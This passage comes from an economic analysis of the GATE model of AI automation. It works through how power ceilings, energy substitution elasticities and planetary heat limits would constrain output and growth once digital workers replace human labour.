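1e24 / (9 × ln 10) ≈ 4.8e22 effective FLOP per year

which is about a twentieth of the maximum. The next table converts both figures into power and compares them with the human workforce, which *GATE* puts at 3.6 billion.

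| | Starting efficiencies | Software 100 times and chips 10 times better |
|---|---|---|
| One digital worker, hardest task | 44 kW | 44 W |
| One digital worker, average over all tasks | 2.1 kW | 2.1 W |
| 3.6 billion digital workers, spread evenly | 7,700 GW | 7.7 GW |
| 3.6 billion digital workers, all on the hardest task | 160,000 GW | 160 GW |

Matching the human workforce with AI would take about six times the generating capacity of the United States at starting efficiencies, but less power than AI already uses after a thousandfold improvement in efficiency.

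A planner would assign more digital workers to easy tasks than to hard ones, because they need much less power there, even though a surplus on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. At GATE's default elasticity, the best allocation provides the same combined labour with about a tenth of the power in the third row.

The figure for the hardest task is very uncertain. GATE's developers start from an estimate of the brain's computation and raise it because the brain is unusually efficient. They allow values a hundred times lower or higher, a range of 440 watts to 4.4 megawatts at starting efficiencies. All of these figures assume that training has continued well past the point of full automation. When AI has only just become able to perform a task by reasoning for longer, the task can take up to 100,000 times as much computation.

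### When a shortage of digital workers reduces output

With GATE's default values, the exponent on labour, 0.65, is the same number as the substitution parameter ρ with the sign reversed. The two cancel, and the production function becomes

Y = A × K^0.35 / M

where M is the average, over all tasks, of the number of workers on each task raised to the power −0.65. A task with few workers adds a lot to M and so lowers output, while a task that already has many workers adds little.

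Suppose AI can perform half of all tasks, and there are ten digital workers for every human. The humans all work on the other half. Taking an even spread of the human workforce over every task as one unit, each automated task has 20 units of labour and each remaining task has 2:

M = ½ × 20^(−0.65) + ½ × 2^(−0.65) ≈ 0.390

Halving the power available to AI halves the number of digital workers:

M = ½ × 10^(−0.65) + ½ × 2^(−0.65) ≈ 0.431

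Output falls to 0.390 / 0.431, or about 91%, of its earlier level. The loss is small because the tasks that people still do were already the main constraint.

After full automation, once digital workers greatly outnumber people on every task, halving their number halves combined labour. Output then falls to 0.5^0.65, or 64%, of its earlier level. The table extends the calculation to other cases, allowing people to return to automated tasks when that raises output.

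| Share of tasks AI can perform | Digital workers per human | Loss with half the power | Loss with a tenth of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 3% | 15% |
| 50% | 10 | 9% | 39% |
| 90% | 10 | 33% | 67% |
| 100% | 10 | 33% | 67% |
| 100% | Very many | 36% | 78% |

These losses are calculated with capital held fixed. If the shortage persisted after full automation, investors would also build fewer factories and offices, because each would have less labour to work with. Capital would eventually shrink in proportion to output, and halving the power would then halve output.

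Whether power is scarce depends on how far training has gone. In the case with half the tasks automated, ten digital workers per human would draw about 5 gigawatts at starting efficiencies if no task relied on extra reasoning. If the hardest of those tasks had only just become automatable, the same workers would draw about 200,000 gigawatts. A power ceiling therefore limits output most when developers use AI for tasks it can barely do.

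The same effect also matters at the date of full automation. On the middle supply path, AI reaches GATE's threshold in early 2035, with about 540 gigawatts of power and software about 90 times as efficient as in 2025. AI could then perform every task, but the hardest ones would take so much computation that people would still do them. If half of the computation runs digital workers and people can switch tasks freely, as GATE assumes by default, the best allocation gives digital workers the easiest 82% of tasks and puts the whole human workforce on the other 18%. Halving AI's power at that point would cut output by about 9%. The 36% loss applies only after further training and better software let digital workers do even the hardest tasks with little computation.

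### Growth under a fixed ceiling

After full automation, combined labour is proportional to the physical computation that runs digital workers, multiplied by software efficiency. If power limits that computation, and the share going to digital workers stays constant, output grows at the rate

g_output = 0.65 × (g_power + g_efficiency + g_software) + 0.35 × g_capital

Capital can't grow faster than output indefinitely. When the two grow at the same rate, the equation simplifies to

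g_output = g_power + g_efficiency + g_software

Under a fixed ceiling, g_power is zero, and growth falls to the combined rate at which chips and software improve. Without a ceiling, the planner can also increase output by buying more chips of the same kind every year. The next table uses GATE's rate of software progress after a hundredfold improvement, 0.08, and several rates for power and chips. All rates are continuous.

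| Power | Chip efficiency | Software | Growth from AI labour alone | Growth once capital keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 32% a year (0.28) | 0.34 | 0.08 | 45% | 70% |
| Fixed | 0.34 | 0.08 | 27% | 42% |
| Fixed | 0.10 | 0.08 | 12% | 18% |
| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The figures in the last column require a very large amount of building. Even if an economy invested half its output, its capital could grow by 42% a year only if that capital were worth less than one year's output. GATE starts with capital worth about four times yearly output, so growth would stay nearer the lower figure for some time.

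World output has recently grown by about 3% a year on average, according to the announcement of *GATE*. Under a fixed power ceiling, growth would stay well above that as long as chips and software keep improving at the rates in the table. *GATE* notes that models of this type often predict a plateau in growth after full automation, meaning that output keeps rising at a steady rate. Under a fixed ceiling, output itself levels off once chips and software reach their limits. That could take a long time, because on the middle path software could still improve about 110-fold after early 2035, and chips about 14-fold, before reaching the limits used earlier. Together these gains would allow about 1,500 times as much AI labour from the same power.

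### Energy outside computing

An economy that produced many times more goods would also need energy for its factories, vehicles, buildings and robots. In GATE, none of these require energy. Its digital workers can perform physical tasks without bodies, and its conventional capital runs without fuel.

The omitted amounts are larger than anything in the computing projections. The world uses about 5e20 joules a year from all sources, an average of 16,000 gigawatts, while AI gets 167 gigawatts in 2030 on the middle supply path. If output grew by 20% in a year and each unit of output took as much energy as before, the world would need another 3,200 gigawatts. If robots drew an average of 500 watts each, an illustrative assumption, one for every worker in the world would add 1,800 gigawatts. The computation to direct them could take less than 10 gigawatts once software and chips had improved a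 thousandfold.

The main uncertainty is how much energy each unit of output will need. In *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2025) measure the inverse, GDP per kilowatt-hour of energy. Across countries from 1965 to 2018, they find an almost linear relationship between GDP and energy use on logarithmic scales. GDP per kilowatt-hour has nevertheless risen steadily in advanced economies for about 40 years.

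Energy productivity can also fall. In England and Wales, GDP per kilowatt-hour dropped from about $0.21 before industrialisation to $0.11 in the early coal and steam era, then recovered only to about $0.13. Contucci and colleagues think AI could cause a similar decline, because companies are adopting it for profit before anyone has a settled theory of how it works. Electrification and microelectronics, which followed established science, caused no such drop. But the argument relies heavily on one historical case, and data centres are not the main users of energy in today's economy, as steam engines were in theirs. AI could also raise energy productivity if most of the extra output were software, design and advice, or if AI made factories and power grids more efficient.

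*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* reports that world energy use grew by 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024. Output grew by around 3% a year, so output per unit of energy rose by about 1% a year. As a rough estimate, if total energy use were fixed and output per unit of energy kept rising at that pace, output could grow by only about 1% a year, however many digital workers there were. This assumes that no other input can substitute for energy, whereas in GATE other inputs can substitute for the fixed factor.

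### Testing GATE's fixed factor

Benzell and Fradkin concluded that if GATE represents energy at all, it does so through F, the factor in fixed supply. A user can test this by setting F's exponent, μ, above zero and treating F as the world's energy. With μ at 0.05, 5% of income goes to energy.

Changing F in GATE has no effect, because the model adjusts general productivity so that output in the first year still matches the real world. To simulate a shortage, an analyst has to keep general productivity fixed and then reduce F. Output then changes in proportion to F^μ.

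| Energy lost | Loss of output, μ = 0.05 | Loss of output, μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 3% | 19% |
| 90% | 11% | 50% |
| 99% | 21% | 75% |

With μ at 0.05, the economy could lose 99% of its energy and still produce 79% of its output, which no real economy could do. This result comes from the Cobb-Douglas production function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results together, so its elasticity of substitution is always one.

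The same form weakens the fixed factor's effect on growth. After full automation, with capital keeping pace, output grows at 85% of the rate of AI labour if μ is 0.1, and at 54% if μ is 0.3. Output therefore keeps rising as long as AI labour does, even though energy never increases.

Benzell and Fradkin suggest making F a gross complement to the other inputs, which means giving it an elasticity of substitution below one. An analyst can do this with the formula that GATE already uses for tasks:

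Y = [s × E^r + (1 − s) × V^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here E is energy relative to its starting level, V is the combined contribution of labour and capital, and s is energy's initial share of income, which is 5% in the table. Output starts at 1.

| Elasticity σ | Loss if energy falls 10% | Loss if energy falls 50% | Energy's income share after the 50% fall | Maximum output with energy fixed |
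|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3% | 5% | No maximum |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 5% | 10% | 20 times |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 31% | 96% | 1.4 times |
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 100% | 1 time |

If energy supply and energy efficiency stay fixed, unlimited digital workers and factories could raise output by only 40% with an elasticity of 0.1, but twentyfold with an elasticity of 0.5. The choice of elasticity therefore determines whether a model with fixed energy can produce a takeoff.

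### Small cost shares and large shortages

Economists often judge an input's importance by its share of costs, an approach based on a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a 1% fall in one industry's productivity reduces total output by about 1% times that industry's sales as a share of GDP. By the same reasoning, if energy receives 5% of income, a 1% fall in its supply should reduce output by about 0.05%. An energy shortage therefore looks minor for the economy by this measure, just as electricity's small share of the cost of compute makes a power shortage look minor for data centres.

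The theorem holds exactly only for very small changes. In the table above, a 10% loss of energy reduces output by about the same amount for elasticities of 1 and 0.5, and by only slightly more for 0.1. A 50% loss reduces output by anywhere from 3% to 31%, although energy starts with the same share of income in every case. As energy becomes scarcer, its share rises, and each additional loss reduces output more than the one before.

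David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi studied such large changes in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). They extended Hulten's theorem to include how easily industries can replace one input with another and how quickly workers and capital can move. These effects make bad shocks worse and good shocks less beneficial. In their calculations, including these effects almost triples the estimated damage the 1970s oil shocks did to world output.

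The same asymmetry applies to automation. Complementarity reduces the benefit of abundant digital labour, which is a very large positive shock to one group of inputs, and increases the damage from an energy shortage, which is a negative shock to an input with a small initial cost share. An analyst who used today's cost shares for both would therefore overestimate the growth from automation and underestimate the harm from the shortage.

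In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson estimated how easily the American economy can replace energy. They found very little short-run substitution between energy and the combination of capital and labour, which suggests that the bottom rows of the table apply. Energy is easier to do without in the long run, because high energy prices lead companies to develop energy-saving technology. This progress accelerated when the oil shocks hit.

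A takeoff could compress decades of growth into a few years, leaving little time to replace machines and buildings with more efficient ones, so the low short-run elasticity is more suitable. Advanced AI might speed up research on saving energy, but installing the results would still take time. A reasonable approach is to run the model with an elasticity near 0.1 for the first few years of a shortage, and to let energy efficiency improve faster as the shortage continues. GATE's fixed factor can't represent the low initial elasticity or the faster efficiency gains.

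### Industrial expansion and planetary limits

A fixed energy supply is a poor assumption if AI and robots can build power stations. In the proposed industrial explosion, AI first directs human workers more effectively, and robots later take over physical work, including building more robots. Their factories would also make solar panels, turbines and power lines, so the energy supply would grow with the rest of the economy.

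*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder explained in an interview with the research organisation Forethought that the estimate comes from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. They show how much steel, machinery and electricity it takes to produce more steel, machinery and electricity. If labour is free, the economy can reinvest its output, and the tables show how fast the whole system could reproduce itself. Binder finds annual doubling even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and doesn't regard scarce raw materials as a hard barrier.

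If this is right, a power ceiling matters most before robots can do construction work. After that, the automated economy can produce electricity like any other good. But the estimate applies to an economy that is already fully automated, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly today's builders could relieve a shortage that delays automation. Input-output tables also describe average production under existing conditions, so they omit the extra cost of expanding every industry at once, which GATE's adjustment costs are meant to capture.

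Rapid expansion would eventually meet the limits of the planet. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how long exponential growth in energy use could continue. The time to each limit is

t = k / r

where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of how many times energy use can multiply before reaching the limit. For fuels, which run out as people use them, the logarithm also depends on the growth rate. Nachtrieb and Smith start from world energy use of 633 exajoules a year, about a quarter more than Epoch AI's figure, and use a growth rate of 15%.

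The next table adds a column for energy use that doubles every year, as it would in an industrial explosion with no gain in energy productivity. It also adds a limit of 1% extra heat, similar to the one behind GATE's cap on physical compute.

| Limit | Years at 15% growth | Years with annual doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 27 | 6 |
| Energy use equal to all the sunlight that reaches Earth | 61 | 13 |
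| Waste heat brings Earth's surface to the boiling point of water | 67 | 14 |
| Fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans | 147 | 34 |

Serious effects would come well before the boiling point. Even 1% more heat would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, before counting feedbacks such as additional water vapour. The waste-heat limits apply to fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels mostly use energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, so an economy powered by sunlight could use far more energy before warming the planet as much.

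The 67-year figure depends on an unrealistic starting point. The 15% growth rate comes from data centres, which use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all energy use from the first year. If only the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2025 grew at that rate, the boiling point would be reached in about 106 years. In their separate, more careful simulation, energy use outside AI grows by only 2% a year. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper presents collecting solar energy in space as the obvious next step.

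Neither growth rate is a forecast. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that higher energy prices could reduce AI's profitability and that better efficiency could offset some of the demand. Still, the calculation usefully bounds the industrial explosion. If output doubled every year and energy productivity didn't improve, the economy would reach the 1% heat limit in about six years unless it relied mainly on sunlight. Seven years later, it would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth. After that, output could grow only as fast as energy productivity, unless people collected energy in space.
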